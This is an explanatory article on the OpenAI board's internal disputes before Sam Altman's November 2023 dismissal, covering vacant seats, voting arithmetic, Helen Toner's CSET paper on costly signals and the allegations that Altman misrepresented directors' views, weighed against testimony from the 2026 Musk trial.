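# Tensions on the OpenAI board before November 2023 and the dispute over Helen Toner's CSET paper

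## How OpenAI's board worked and who sat on it

On 17 November 2023, the board of the nonprofit that controlled OpenAI, the San Francisco company that makes ChatGPT, dismissed the company's chief executive, Sam Altman. The directors gave the public very little explanation, and the company took him back five days later. Later reporting, sworn testimony and a 2026 trial revealed that in the months before the dismissal, the directors had been fighting over who should fill the board's empty seats, over a research paper that the director Helen Toner had co-written, and over whether they could believe what Altman told them.

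### A nonprofit in charge of a company

OpenAI began in December 2015 as a nonprofit research lab. Its mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning highly autonomous systems that outdo humans at most economically valuable work, benefits all of humanity. Donations did not cover the computing power its researchers wanted, so in March 2019 its leaders set up a for-profit subsidiary that could take investors' money. OpenAI (2019) called this a "capped-profit" company. First-round investors could earn up to 100 times what they put in, and anything beyond that belonged to the nonprofit.

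The nonprofit's board controlled the new company. Only a minority of directors could hold financial stakes in it at one time, and only directors without stakes could vote on decisions where investors' interests might conflict with the mission. Investors and employees signed agreements that the company's obligation to the OpenAI Charter, a statement of principles, came first, "even at the expense of some or all of their financial stake". Their paperwork began with a notice to that effect in a big purple box.

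Directors have a fiduciary duty, which is a duty to act for someone else's benefit. Directors of an ordinary company owe it to the company and its shareholders, while OpenAI's directors owed it to the nonprofit's purpose. Altman told Congress in May 2023 that the nonprofit's "principal beneficiary is humanity, not OpenAI investors". *Not for Private Gain* (2025), an open letter from lawyers, former employees and others who opposed a later plan to end the nonprofit's control, quotes this testimony. The for-profit's operating agreement, quoted in a follow-up letter from the same campaign, required the company's duties to the mission and the Charter to "take precedence over any obligation to generate a profit". The attorneys general of Delaware and California could enforce the directors' duty.

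The board could therefore dismiss a chief executive who was making investors rich, without having to show that he was bad for business. *The Untold Nonprofit Story of OpenAI*, an article on a Columbia law blog, argues that the directors were acting responsibly if they were judging whether Altman was advancing the nonprofit's purposes. Under the Charter, OpenAI could fulfill its mission without building AGI itself, if its work helped others to achieve beneficial AGI. The Charter also committed OpenAI to stop competing with a safety-conscious project that came close to building AGI first.

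The board therefore depended on accurate information from OpenAI's managers. Directors who do not work at a company know mostly what its managers tell them, and a board cannot judge whether a product launch serves humanity if it doesn't know about the launch. A chief executive who isn't fully honest is a problem for any board, but OpenAI's board had almost no staff of its own, so it would find it nearly impossible to do its job under one.

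The structure has changed since 2023. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation in October 2025. The foundation held 26% of the reorganised company at the time, and it still appoints the company's directors.

### The nine directors

Nine people sat on the board at the start of 2023.

| Director | Who they were | On the board since |
|---|---|---|
| Sam Altman | Co-founder and chief executive of OpenAI | 2015 |
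| Greg Brockman | Co-founder and president of OpenAI, chairman of the board | By the end of 2017 |
| Ilya Sutskever | Co-founder and chief scientist of OpenAI | By the end of 2017 |
| Reid Hoffman | Co-founder of LinkedIn and venture capitalist, whose charitable foundation had invested in OpenAI | March 2018 |
| Adam D'Angelo | Chief executive of the question-and-answer site Quora, formerly chief technology officer of Facebook | April 2018 |
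| Tasha McCauley | Technology entrepreneur, chief executive of GeoSim Systems | By the end of 2018 |
| Shivon Zilis | Technology investor, adviser to OpenAI from 2016 | 2019 or 2020 |
| Will Hurd | Former Republican congressman and former CIA officer | May 2021 |
| Helen Toner | Director of strategy at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University | September 2021 |

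Most of these dates come from John Loeber's *A Timeline of the OpenAI Board*, which he compiled from tax filings, archived web pages and LinkedIn profiles the day after the dismissal. The sources sometimes conflict. OpenAI listed Zilis as a director in March 2019, but its tax filings first named her for 2020, and California Insider also dates her service from 2020. Loeber found no announcement of McCauley's appointment. According to his LinkedIn profile, Hoffman left in January 2023, two months before the press reported it, so the board of nine may have lasted only a few weeks into the year.

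Of the nine directors, only Altman, Brockman and Sutskever worked for OpenAI. By July Hoffman, Zilis and Hurd had left, which left D'Angelo, McCauley and Toner as the independent directors. OpenAI used "independent" to mean only that they held no equity in the company. Loeber objected that D'Angelo was building Poe, a chat platform that partly used OpenAI's models and partly competed with them. He also thought Toner's and McCauley's votes were predictable because both sat on the six-person advisory board of the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research group that received money from the grantmaker Open Philanthropy. Serving on the same advisory board is weak evidence of how two people will vote, and Loeber was careful to say that he was not accusing anyone of acting on a conflict.

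Zilis is the mother of four of Elon Musk's children. Musk co-founded OpenAI, left its board in 2018 and later started a rival company, xAI. According to local television station KTVU's live blog of the 2026 trial, *Federal jury verdict sides with OpenAI's Altman over Elon Musk*, Zilis had kept her romantic relationship with Musk secret from Altman and Brockman.

### How Toner came to the board

Toner's appointment has attracted more suspicion than any other director's. The background to it dates from four years earlier, in March 2017, when Open Philanthropy recommended a grant of $30 million to OpenAI over three years (Open Philanthropy 2017). As part of the arrangement, Open Philanthropy's executive director, Holden Karnofsky, joined OpenAI's board and was to oversee OpenAI's safety and governance work with one other director. Open Philanthropy disclosed at the time that Karnofsky shared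 a house with Dario Amodei, then a researcher at OpenAI, and was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela.

The Amodeis later left to found Anthropic, which became one of OpenAI's main competitors. Karnofsky, who was married to Daniela Amodei, resigned from OpenAI's board in the autumn of 2021, citing the potential conflict of interest. Toner, who had worked at Open Philanthropy, had joined the board on 8 September. OpenAI's announcement (2021) stressed her knowledge of AI policy, and Altman said he was delighted. Between October and November, OpenAI removed Karnofsky's name from the list of directors on its website and added Toner's.

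Loeber inferred from this sequence, and from Karnofsky and Toner's shared employer, that Karnofsky had picked her to take his seat. That is a reasonable guess, but OpenAI didn't mention Karnofsky in its announcement or say that Toner was taking over anyone's seat. A reader of Loeber's timeline added that the deal that gave Karnofsky his seat had covered only three years and had expired well before 2021. If that is right, Karnofsky could have recommended Toner but not appointed her.

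The question came up again in the litigation. In October 2025, OpenAI's lawyer asked Sutskever under oath about Toner's connection to Open Philanthropy, then about its connection to Karnofsky, and his to the Amodeis and Anthropic, before turning to Toner's paper. The lawyer was plainly suggesting that Toner might have favoured a competitor. But these connections are jobs and family relationships, and none of them shows that anyone at Anthropic influenced what Toner did as a director.

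### The dismissal and the return

On 17 November 2023, Sutskever, D'Angelo, McCauley and Toner removed Altman as chief executive and director, and Brockman as chairman. In a public statement, OpenAI (2023) said that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board", and that this had hindered the board in exercising its responsibilities. The statement contained no example. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, became interim chief executive, and Brockman quit the same day.

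Within three days, more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees, including Sutskever, had signed a letter threatening to leave unless the board resigned. Altman was back by 22 November. In messages to staff, he and Bret Taylor named a new board of three: Taylor, a former Salesforce executive, as chair; Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary; and D'Angelo, the only member of the previous board to stay. They also promised an independent review and gave Microsoft, which had invested billions in the company, a non-voting observer. The law firm WilmerHale carried out the review and concluded that Altman's conduct had not required his removal. OpenAI (2024) announced his return to the board that March.

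The directors had the legal power to fire Altman, but they had no comparable power to keep the staff, and without the staff there was little to govern. The employees were also not neutral judges of Altman's honesty. *The Untold Nonprofit Story of OpenAI* notes that they had an interest in cashing in on a valuation of $80 billion to $90 billion, and their letter might have carried more weight without that interest.

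### The evidence and its limits

The directors explained so little that most of the explanation in November and December 2023 came from journalists, who relied on anonymous sources. On 21 November The New York Times described a board that had been divided for more than a year. The software developer Simon Willison, in *Before Altman’s Ouster, OpenAI’s Board Was Divided and Feuding*, a blog post named after the Times article, called it the first reporting he had seen with even a glimmer of an explanation. The Times attributed one episode to "three people familiar with the attempt" and did not identify them further.

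Early reports like these are valuable because they show which explanations were going around before anyone had given evidence or settled on a legal position. But the two camps were fighting for control of the company that week, and each had reasons to talk to reporters. The New Yorker later reported that Airbnb's chief executive, Brian Chesky, who was helping Altman plan his return, had sent a journalist negative information about the board. Matching stories in two newspapers also can't be counted as two pieces of evidence, since the same person may have called both.

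When she left the board, Toner (2023) wrote that the decision to fire Altman had been about the board's ability to supervise the company, and she denied any wish to slow OpenAI's work. She gave no particulars until May 2024, in an interview that Hetzner (2024) described in Fortune as her first extensive remarks on the subject. Because she made specific claims under her own name, others can contradict them and readers can compare them with what she says later. But the interview gave only one side's account, six months after the events and not under oath. It is good evidence of Toner's stated reasons and weaker evidence of what Altman did.

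Keach Hagey, a Wall Street Journal reporter, published *The Optimist* in 2025, and the journalist Karen Hao published *Empire of AI* the same year. Books can put events in order and fill in scenes that daily reporting missed, but readers often can't tell whose memory a scene rests on. OpenAI's lawyer read Sutskever sentences from an article Hagey had published in March 2025, for which he had not spoken to her, and asked whether they were true. Sutskever confirmed that he had been waiting for a moment when the make-up of the board would allow Altman to be replaced. He denied that he had expected employees to cheer, and said he had expected them not to feel strongly either way. Those answers reflect respectably on reporting of this kind, but they are also a reason not to rely on its descriptions of anyone's state of mind.

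Sutskever was answering in a deposition, which is testimony under oath before a trial. Musk had sued Altman, Brockman, OpenAI and Microsoft in 2024 over the alleged betrayal of OpenAI's nonprofit mission, and lawyers on both sides questioned the main figures in 2025. TechYes' *Highlights musk v altman openai* (2026) describes the release of thousands of pages of evidence before the trial, including partial depositions of Altman, Sutskever, Brockman, Murati, Toner and McCauley. A deposition is better evidence than an interview because witnesses who lie commit perjury and a hostile lawyer can ask follow-up questions. But the witnesses were recalling events two years old, and Sutskever repeatedly said that he did not remember. Testifying under oath also doesn't make second-hand knowledge more reliable, and Sutskever conceded that parts of the memo he had written for the independent directors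 rested on what Murati had told him.

In April 2026 The New Yorker published a long investigation that described internal messages and documents Sutskever and others had collected for the board in 2023. Messages written at the time can't be revised to suit a later dispute, as testimony can, but the people who selected these were building a case against Altman.

The trial opened in Oakland later that month. The case was about Musk's donations and OpenAI's turn to profit, and Altman's dealings with his board were a side issue. Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026) reported that Musk's lawyers raised them largely to damage Altman's credibility, using testimony from Murati, Sutskever and Toner. Jurors watched Toner and Murati on video, according to the Daily Journal and Futurism. The judge warned jurors that lawyers' questions are not facts, which also matters when reading the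 coverage. For instance, Musk's lawyer asked Altman whether he knew that McCauley had accused him of creating a "toxic culture of lying", and Altman replied that he was not aware of it in those words. The exchange alone does not establish what McCauley said.

KTVU reported that on 18 May 2026 the jury took less than two hours to find that Musk had sued too late. The judge accepted the finding and dismissed his claims. The jury therefore did not have to decide whether Altman had been honest with his directors.

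Almost everyone who testified had something to gain or lose:

- Altman was defending his position as well as his name. Musk wanted him and Brockman out of their jobs and was seeking tens of billions of dollars, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*, while running a competitor.
- Sutskever still held a financial interest in OpenAI, which had grown since he left, and he thought OpenAI was probably paying his lawyers. His criticism of Altman therefore ran against his own pocket, which counts in its favour. He had also founded another AI company, Safe Superintelligence.
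- Murati runs a new AI company too, Thinking Machines Lab.
- Josh Achiam, an OpenAI employee who testified for the defence, put his stake in the company at more than $50 million.
- Toner and McCauley had held no equity as independent directors. But they had voted for a dismissal that collapsed within days, and they had every reason to want people to think it justified.

Because these witnesses have opposing interests, the facts they agree on are the most reliable. Altman agreed under cross-examination that there had been "a breakdown of trust between me and the board", but he attributed it to misunderstandings and denied trying to deceive anyone.

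## The empty seats and the failure to fill them

Three of OpenAI's nine directors left between January and July 2023, and the board did not replace any of them. By the summer, four votes were enough to dismiss Altman, and he no longer had the votes to appoint anyone new.

### Three departures

Hoffman, who had co-founded Inflection AI, maker of the chatbot Pi, was the first to leave. He said he was stepping down from OpenAI's board to avoid the appearance of a conflict of interest. Two days after Altman's dismissal, Semafor's *Reid Hoffman was privately unhappy about leaving OpenAI’s board* (2023) quoted people familiar with the situation who said Altman had asked him to go and was adamant about it. Hoffman had played down his part in Inflection, telling people it existed largely to help its other co-founder, Mustafa Suleyman. Hoffman declined to comment, and Altman did not respond.

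Both accounts could be true. Altman could have insisted that Hoffman leave, and Hoffman could then have given his rival company as the reason. But D'Angelo kept his seat despite Poe, which Loeber considered a more direct conflict than Hoffman's investments.

Zilis resigned on 23 March. Loeber listed her reasons as unknown and treated talk of her children with Musk as speculation. A reader of his timeline replied that the children were already widely known about by then, and that she left only after Musk had broken Twitter's contract with OpenAI and begun attacking the company in public. That explanation fits the timing better, but it comes from one anonymous reader.

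At the trial on 6 May 2026, Zilis testified about her time on the board. She had agreed with Musk to keep his paternity of her twins confidential and, according to California Insider, did not tell the board until Business Insider found out. Brockman testified that other directors wanted to remove her, and that he and Altman voted to let her stay because they trusted her to keep the conflict with Musk under control.

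She nevertheless criticised Altman's leadership, complaining that OpenAI had released ChatGPT without first informing the board. She also said that discussions of a power deal with Helion, a nuclear energy company in which Altman and Brockman held stakes, had lacked "candor". She had come to share Musk's worry that Microsoft had captured OpenAI. OpenAI's lawyers answered that she had approved multibillion-dollar Microsoft deals in 2021 and 2023.

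Zilis lives with Musk and was at first a party to his lawsuit, so she had reason to help his case. Her votes are better evidence than her testimony of what she thought about Microsoft, but they are not evidence either way about ChatGPT or Helion.

Hurd left on 13 July to run for president and dropped out of the race three months later. The same reader of Loeber's timeline thought Hurd had to resign because a tax-exempt charity may not take part in election campaigns. The certificate of incorporation attached to OpenAI's *Initial Registration Form* (2017), a filing with California's attorney general, contains that ban. It applies to the organisation, not to a director's private candidacy, so it may not have required Hurd to resign, though his decision is understandable.

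### The search for new directors

OpenAI had filled board seats quickly in 2018, when it had two new directors about two months after Musk left in February. In 2023 the seats stayed empty, and the board had only six directors when it dismissed Altman. Marissa Mayer, a former chief executive of Yahoo, wrote that most companies of OpenAI's size and consequence had between 8 and 15 directors.

The New York Times, citing two people familiar with the board's deliberations, reported that the board had vetted four candidates for one position and could not agree on any of them. It said the stalemate hardened the divide separating Altman and Brockman from the other directors.

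According to TBPN Digest's *Inside Sam Altman's firing* (2025), a summary of an excerpt from Hagey's book, the board deadlocked for a year over which AI safety expert to add. Altman and Brockman repeatedly blocked candidates other directors wanted, including Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy. Toner and McCauley were frustrated because they lacked the technical depth to judge how risky OpenAI's models were. A specialist on the board could have told them when a reassurance from management was wrong.

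The summary misspells both Cotra's and McCauley's names, so its other details may be unreliable too. But both it and the Times describe a long deadlock with Altman and Brockman on one side. If the deadlock lasted a year, it began before Hoffman left, so the directors would already have been arguing about a safety expert when the board was full.

Semafor's sources said Altman had been trying to add directors in the months before his dismissal. Both camps wanted new directors but disagreed about whom to appoint.

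It is less clear why Altman and Brockman objected to Cotra. One possible reason is that she worked for Open Philanthropy, Toner's former employer and one of the main funders of effective altruism. This movement tries to work out how to do the most good, and many of its members worry about AI. McCauley sat on the UK board of Effective Ventures, a charity in the same movement, so Altman might have seen Cotra as a third vote for that camp. Peter Thiel, an early backer of OpenAI, had repeatedly warned him that effective altruists had "taken over" the company, TBPN Digest reports. But Altman seems to have deflected those warnings, so this explanation is only a guess.

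### How the votes added up

Altman and Brockman held only two of the six board seats and couldn't block an appointment by voting against it, so a quarrel between them and the other four directors doesn't fully explain the stalemate.

OpenAI's registration form includes the bylaws it adopted in January 2016. OpenAI had no shareholders to elect directors, so the bylaws made the directors themselves the nonprofit's "members" and gave the members the exclusive right to elect and remove directors. Electing a director required a majority of the members present, in person or by proxy. The members could remove a director at any time, with or without cause. The bylaws had no procedure for breaking a tie, so a candidate with exactly half the votes lost, and no outside body could settle the matter. Annual elections couldn't break a deadlock either, because each director stayed until the members elected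 a successor.

These rules capped the board at seven, so OpenAI must have amended them before 2023, but the majority rule seems to have survived. The Economist's *OpenAI’s weird governance structure meant investors had no say over Sam Altman* relied on the 2016 text to explain the dismissal, and the BBC's *How OpenAI created the perfect conditions for chaos* reported that any four of the six directors could act. According to Shopifreaks' *OpenAI changed its bylaws in 2025 to make it harder to fire* (2026), the law professor David Schizer, Musk's expert witness in 2026, found that a simple majority of the nonprofit board could dismiss the chief executive until October 2025. Dismissal now requires two-thirds of the for-profit's non-employee directors.

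The table below shows the vote count after each departure, assuming that everyone attended and that Hoffman, Zilis and Hurd would have sided with Altman and Brockman. Sutskever appears in both of the last two columns because his vote could have gone either way.

| Board | Directors | Votes needed | Altman's side plus Sutskever | Independent directors plus Sutskever |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of 2023 | 9 | 5 | 6 | 4 |
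| After Hoffman left | 8 | 5 | 5 | 4 |
| After Zilis left | 7 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| After Hurd left | 6 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| If Toner had gone too | 5 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Sutskever and the three independent directors had enough votes to remove Altman from 23 March, when Zilis resigned. They still did after Hurd left on 13 July, but Altman lost his majority. Until then, Altman, Brockman, Hurd and Sutskever could have appointed a new director over the objections of the other three. Afterwards, Altman, Brockman and Sutskever needed the vote of at least one independent director.

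In *OpenAI #12*, a blog post on Hagey's reporting, Zvi Mowshowitz finds it hard to believe that Altman let three directors leave without being replaced, and calls the failure "a truly epic level of incompetence". He counts five of the original nine directors as loyal to Altman even without Sutskever. Those five must include Zilis, whose testimony makes her loyalty less certain. If she had joined Sutskever and the independent directors at the start of the year, they would have had five of the nine votes. But Altman and Brockman had recently helped to save her seat, and she had voted for the Microsoft deals, so Mowshowitz may well be right about how she would have voted.

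Loeber thought the dismissal would have been less likely if even one of the three had stayed. A seventh director might have talked the others out of it or warned Altman, and Semafor made a similar point about Hoffman's stature. Blocking the dismissal by vote would have taken two of the three, because four votes are a majority of seven but not of eight.

The same arithmetic makes the stalemate harder to understand. From late March onwards, Sutskever and the three independent directors could have appointed any candidate they all supported. Either he sided with Altman and Brockman on candidates, or the independent directors couldn't agree among themselves, or the board was unwilling to appoint someone over the chief executive's objection. The last would be normal, since directors who expect to keep working together don't usually force a vote that splits them.

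### Sutskever's wait

Sutskever had been considering Altman's removal for at least a year. When OpenAI's lawyer asked what change in the board he had been waiting for, he answered, according to the *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, "That the majority of the board is not obviously friendly with Sam." He said this came about through a series of rapid departures, though he could not remember who had left. He rejected the word "planning" because removal had not been feasible before those departures.

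This testimony is fairly credible. OpenAI's lawyer had an interest in showing that the dismissal was premeditated, but Sutskever had no obvious reason to exaggerate how long he had considered it without telling his chief executive. By his account, he had the idea by November 2022, a year before the dismissal. That was before any of the three directors left and long before Toner's paper, so neither the departures nor the paper can have prompted it.

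Mowshowitz, following Hagey, says Sutskever began looking for a way to replace Altman after a dispute in which Altman had promised both Sutskever and another researcher, Jakub Pachocki, that they could direct OpenAI's research. Sutskever may have had doubts for a year and acted on them only after that dispute. His sworn answer is the better evidence for when the doubts began.

Sutskever also kept his concerns about Altman's management quiet, and he had not dealt with Toner or McCauley often in 2023 before he raised them with Toner. This helps explain why the four board members who might have voted against Altman did not act together between March and the autumn, as they did not yet know that they agreed. Altman had good reason to count Sutskever as a supporter, since Sutskever at one point favoured Toner's departure.

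### The board-control reading

In October 2023, Altman began talking to directors about removing Toner, arguing that her paper had damaged OpenAI. Mowshowitz interprets this as an attempt to gain control of the board, and other commentators argued the same within days of Altman's dismissal.

Altman needed four of the board's six votes to remove Toner, since the 2016 bylaws did not require directors to sit out a vote on their own removal. He had his own vote, Brockman's and, as far as he knew, Sutskever's, so he needed D'Angelo's or McCauley's as well. He could do without a fourth vote if Toner resigned under pressure, or if she stayed away from the meeting, since three is a majority of five. With Toner gone, Altman, Brockman and Sutskever would have had a majority of the remaining five and could have filled the empty seats with people of their choice, after which Altman would no longer have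 needed Sutskever's vote.

Control of the board could also have shifted quickly. Under the 2016 bylaws, members could act without a meeting or prior notice if enough of them signed a written consent, so an independent director who feared losing control could not count on a warning. If the rule was still in force, it also allowed four directors to remove Altman and Brockman from the board by signing a consent. Those four would then be the whole board and could dismiss Altman as chief executive.

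This inference about Altman's motive rests mostly on what he stood to gain. But people often benefit from things they want for other reasons, and his stated reason was the paper. His earlier conduct also counts against the theory. If Semafor's sources were right, he had insisted on the departure of Hoffman, a likely ally, and he then let Hurd go without lining up a successor. Someone counting votes would have done neither. Mowshowitz attributes this to incompetence, which is possible, but then Altman must have gone from oblivious in the spring to calculating in the autumn. It is easier to believe that he started counting votes only once he saw from the stalemate that he couldn't get his own candidates onto the board.

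Even with Toner removed, Sutskever, D'Angelo and McCauley could have dismissed Altman with three votes on a board of five. Altman didn't know that Sutskever was considering dismissing him, so this is weak evidence of his motive, but his position would have depended on how quickly he could add directors.

Mowshowitz also suggests that warnings like Thiel's had made Altman and his allies paranoid about "safety" people, and that this paranoia drove the attempt to force Toner out. Altman would have lobbied the same two directors for the same vote whether he feared Toner's views or wanted her seat.

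## The CSET paper and the attempt to remove Toner

Altman's stated reason for wanting Toner off the board was a paper that is mostly about governments. Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Toner wrote *Decoding Intentions*, which CSET published in October 2023, to help policymakers judge what other states and companies intend to do with AI, and to make their own intentions believable. Its three case studies cover military AI, "democratic AI" (government efforts to build human rights and privacy into the technology), and companies that release large language models, the systems behind chatbots. OpenAI appears in the third.

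### Costly signals

A government might promise to keep its AI weapons under human control whether or not it intended to. Imbrie, Daniels and Toner therefore studied costly signals, which are statements or actions that cause the sender to suffer a political, reputational or financial loss if it doesn't keep its word. A sender that is bluffing has more reason to avoid making such signals. Their paper takes four kinds of costly signal from earlier scholarship and applies them to AI.

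| Kind | When the sender pays | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later, if it breaks a public commitment | A public promise to test and evaluate AI models |
| Sunk costs | At the start | A large investment in facilities for testing AI |
| Installment costs | In the future | Continuing checks on AI systems, or on the use of chips in data centres |
| Reducible costs | At the start, but it can earn the cost back over time | Investment in AI models that people can interpret more easily |

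A public promise costs the sender nothing as long as it keeps it, while a testing facility costs money whatever happens next.

People can also read signals into actions that nobody meant as signals. CSET's *Summary of Decoding Intentions* lists this among the main lessons, and adds that companies may think about the costs differently from governments. A company can launch a product for ordinary commercial reasons, and outsiders will still draw conclusions about how much it cares about safety. Toner and her co-authors thought this had happened to OpenAI.

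### The system card and the delayed chatbot

The paper gave two examples of AI companies that had gone beyond public statements to show that they were developing AI responsibly. OpenAI had published a "system card" with its GPT-4 model in March 2023, and Anthropic had delayed the release of its chatbot, Claude.

A system card describes a model's risks and what its developer has done about them. According to the paper, researchers who wanted to understand GPT-4's risks received the card well, but it did less to convince a wider audience that OpenAI was committed to safety. The paper attributed this to OpenAI's other actions, above all the release of ChatGPT four months earlier.

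In the passage, Toner and her co-authors accepted that OpenAI had meant ChatGPT as a fairly inconspicuous "research preview". They presumed that OpenAI had not published similarly detailed safety tests because ChatGPT ran on an older model, GPT-3.5, which OpenAI's customers were already using. But ChatGPT's popularity alarmed other technology companies, which tried to speed up or get around their own safety and ethics reviews. Toner and her co-authors wrote that Google created a fast track called the "green lane". They found the situation strikingly similar to the race to the bottom that OpenAI had said it wanted to avoid. They also mentioned criticism of OpenAI over copyright, the working conditions of people who label its data, and "jailbreaks", which are tricks for getting a chatbot to ignore its safety rules.

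Reporting from the time supports most of this. A January 2023 article in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2023), based on interviews with six current and former Google and Meta employees, described pressure at both companies to move faster. Meta employees had shared memos urging quicker approval of AI products. However, the article said only that Google had "proposed" a green lane, and pressure to shorten a review doesn't show that anyone released something unsafe as a result.

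The paper was more favorable to Anthropic, which waited to release Claude until another company had put out a similarly capable product. Toner and her co-authors classed the wait as an installment cost because Anthropic stood to lose future revenue that it couldn't recover. They thought Anthropic had accepted this loss to promote better industry norms rather than to gain market share later. They wrote that the wait had shown Anthropic's willingness to avoid the "frantic corner-cutting that the release of ChatGPT appeared to spur".

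That classification depends on Anthropic's motives. If a reputation for caution later brought in customers, the delay would look more like a reducible cost, or like marketing. On a podcast in February 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave much the same account as the paper. NDTV reported him as saying that the company had an early version of Claude in 2022, held it back to avoid starting an arms race, and lost its lead in the market. He was describing his own company's good behaviour more than three years later, so his account is better evidence that the delay happened than of why it happened.

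### Whether the comparison was fair

Each of the paper's claims about OpenAI is defensible, but the comparison is harder on OpenAI than on Anthropic. Toner and her co-authors weighed OpenAI's system card against the company's whole record that year, including unintended consequences. They gave Anthropic credit for a single decision, even though copyright and jailbreaks are problems for Claude too.

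OpenAI had also held back a model, GPT-4, which it finished training in August 2022 and tested for months before releasing it in March 2023. A seven-month delay costs any company revenue, so this too could count as an installment cost, but the paper used the system card as its example of an OpenAI signal. The best defense of that choice is that OpenAI released ChatGPT in the middle of those seven months, so its caution with GPT-4 did little to calm its competitors.

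A study of signals can reasonably count effects that OpenAI didn't intend, since outsiders can't see intentions and have to judge by actions. Counting them would be less reasonable in a ranking of which company was more responsible. Toner could honestly say that she had written a study of signals, but a journalist or regulator in a hurry would probably have taken it for a ranking.

Anthropic's later conduct makes the contrast look even weaker. In February 2026 it rewrote its central safety pledge and, according to Atlas Daily's *Anthropic Rewrites Safety Pledge, Says It Will Race Rivals*, would now keep up with competitors instead of delaying risky AI. Max Tegmark, founder of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, said that all the labs give in to the incentives and that Anthropic was perhaps the most striking case because it had always talked so much about safety.

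Nobody could have known this in October 2023, and it doesn't undo the earlier delay. But the paper treated the delay as a reason to believe Anthropic's commitments, and a company that gives up revenue once can still behave differently when competition gets tougher. The pledge was closer to tying hands, where backing down damages the company's reputation. Criticism like Tegmark's is part of that damage, and the prospect of it didn't stop Anthropic from backing down.

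### Altman's complaint and Toner's defence

A few weeks before his dismissal, Altman met Toner to discuss the paper. The New York Times described the meeting mainly from an email he later sent to colleagues. He complained that the paper seemed to criticise OpenAI's efforts to keep its technology safe while praising Anthropic's approach. He wrote that he had reprimanded Toner and that the paper was dangerous to the company, particularly while the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, was investigating the data OpenAI had used to build its technology.

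Bloomberg's *OpenAI’s Altman Ouster Was Result of Drawn-Out Tensions* (2023) gave a fuller version of this argument. According to a person familiar with the events, Altman worried that if a director said anything critical, regulators might conclude that OpenAI had deeper problems.

This argument is weak, though it has some merit. Most of the paper's discussion of OpenAI concerned the release of ChatGPT and its effect on competitors, which has little to do with an inquiry into data. The remarks about copyright and data labelling are more relevant, and an investigator might have wondered why an OpenAI director was repeating them. But the paper only reported other people's criticisms, which the FTC could have found in the press. Neither the Times nor Bloomberg reported that the agency had noticed the paper.

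Toner defended the paper as an academic study of how hard it is for the public to understand what countries and companies intend to do with AI. Altman was not satisfied, and told his colleagues in the email that he and Toner disagreed about how much damage the paper had done and that any criticism from a board member "carries a lot of weight".

After Altman raised his concerns, Toner emailed the other directors to tell them about the paper and offered to answer questions, according to Bloomberg's source. The Wall Street Journal reported that she told the board she wished she had phrased things better, and that she had been writing for academics and hadn't expected a wider audience. Some OpenAI executives told her that everything about the company ends up in the press. Charles Duhigg wrote in The New Yorker that she apologised to the board for not anticipating how people might perceive the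 paper.

Toner apologized, as Duhigg described it, for misjudging the reaction. None of these accounts mentions her withdrawing what she had written about ChatGPT or Claude. But by apologizing, she still conceded part of Altman's complaint, that a director of OpenAI can't write about the company as if she were any other academic.

### What Altman told the other directors

Altman then approached other directors separately about removing her. He had good reason to want them to think their colleagues already agreed, since he needed D'Angelo's or McCauley's vote to win.

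Several people told Bloomberg that Altman misrepresented directors' views to one another in these conversations and suggested that others shared his opinion that Toner should resign. According to one of them, Altman told some directors that McCauley had said, "Helen's obviously got to go." Bloomberg wrote that McCauley "resisted" this characterisation, a word slightly vaguer than "denied". Bajekal (2023), in *CEO of the Year 2023*, TIME's profile of Altman, reported a similar claim from two people familiar with the discussions, who said Altman had falsely told one director that another believed Toner should go immediately.

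Duhigg's source, who was familiar with the board's discussions, said that directors discovered the problem when they compared notes. The source accused Altman of playing them off against each other by lying about what other people thought. The Decoder's *Sam Altman's short-lived ouster from OpenAI was boardroom power struggle* also reported this accusation. All these accounts appeared within about a week of each other in early December 2023 and seem to come from people close to the board, some of whom may have spoken to more than one publication.

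An OpenAI spokesperson told Bloomberg that its account "significantly differs from Sam's recollection of these conversations". A person familiar with Altman's view told Duhigg that Altman admitted he had been "ham-fisted" in trying to remove a board member but denied trying to manipulate anyone.

Bloomberg's sources said that during the talks about his return, Altman offered to apologise publicly for misrepresenting some directors' views while lobbying for Toner's removal. The directors worried that an apology for this one incident would suggest it was their only reason for firing him, when they believed the problems were more fundamental.

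If Altman made the offer in those words, it is hard to reconcile with the spokesperson's statement. But people in negotiations offer to apologise for things they don't think they did, and Altman badly wanted his job back. He was also pressing the board for a statement clearing him of wrongdoing. The description of what he would apologise for comes from people familiar with the talks, not from a text that Altman wrote.

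In a deposition given after the 2023 reports, Sutskever said that he had discussed Toner's departure with Altman and that "at least at one point, I expressed support". If Altman told the others that Sutskever agreed with him, he may therefore have been telling the truth. The allegation that Altman lied depends mainly on what he allegedly told them about McCauley.

Altman could have misunderstood McCauley. If she told him that the paper was a mistake or that Toner had handled it badly, someone who already wanted Toner gone might have heard more agreement than she meant. This is harder to believe if he really attributed the words "obviously got to go" to her. But the public knows of that quote through an unnamed person's account of what Altman told other directors McCauley had said, and the wording could easily have changed slightly in the retelling.

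Both sides agree that Altman lobbied directors about Toner and did it badly. It also seems likely that he overstated McCauley's view, since the TIME and Bloomberg accounts are consistent and his own side conceded that he was clumsy. It is much less certain that he did so on purpose. Even a careless error was serious for the directors, because they were relying partly on what he told them to decide whether to remove a colleague.

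### Whether a director may publish such criticism

Toner's conduct is open to criticism whatever Altman did afterwards. According to the *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, OpenAI's lawyer asked Sutskever whether the article was appropriate for a board member. He replied that it was "not far from obviously inappropriate" and "a strange thing for her to do". He remembered that it praised Anthropic, but not what its criticism of OpenAI was.

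Sutskever was already considering Altman's removal when the paper came out, so he was not just repeating Altman's complaint. He could distrust Altman and still think Toner had made a mistake.

Most companies would share that view. Directors can ask questions in meetings, demand documents and replace the chief executive, so they don't usually need to criticise the company in public. Altman was right that a director's criticism carries extra authority, partly because she knows things that other people don't. She can also lose her position for criticising an organisation she helps to govern, so readers will assume that she means it, as the theory of costly signals suggests.

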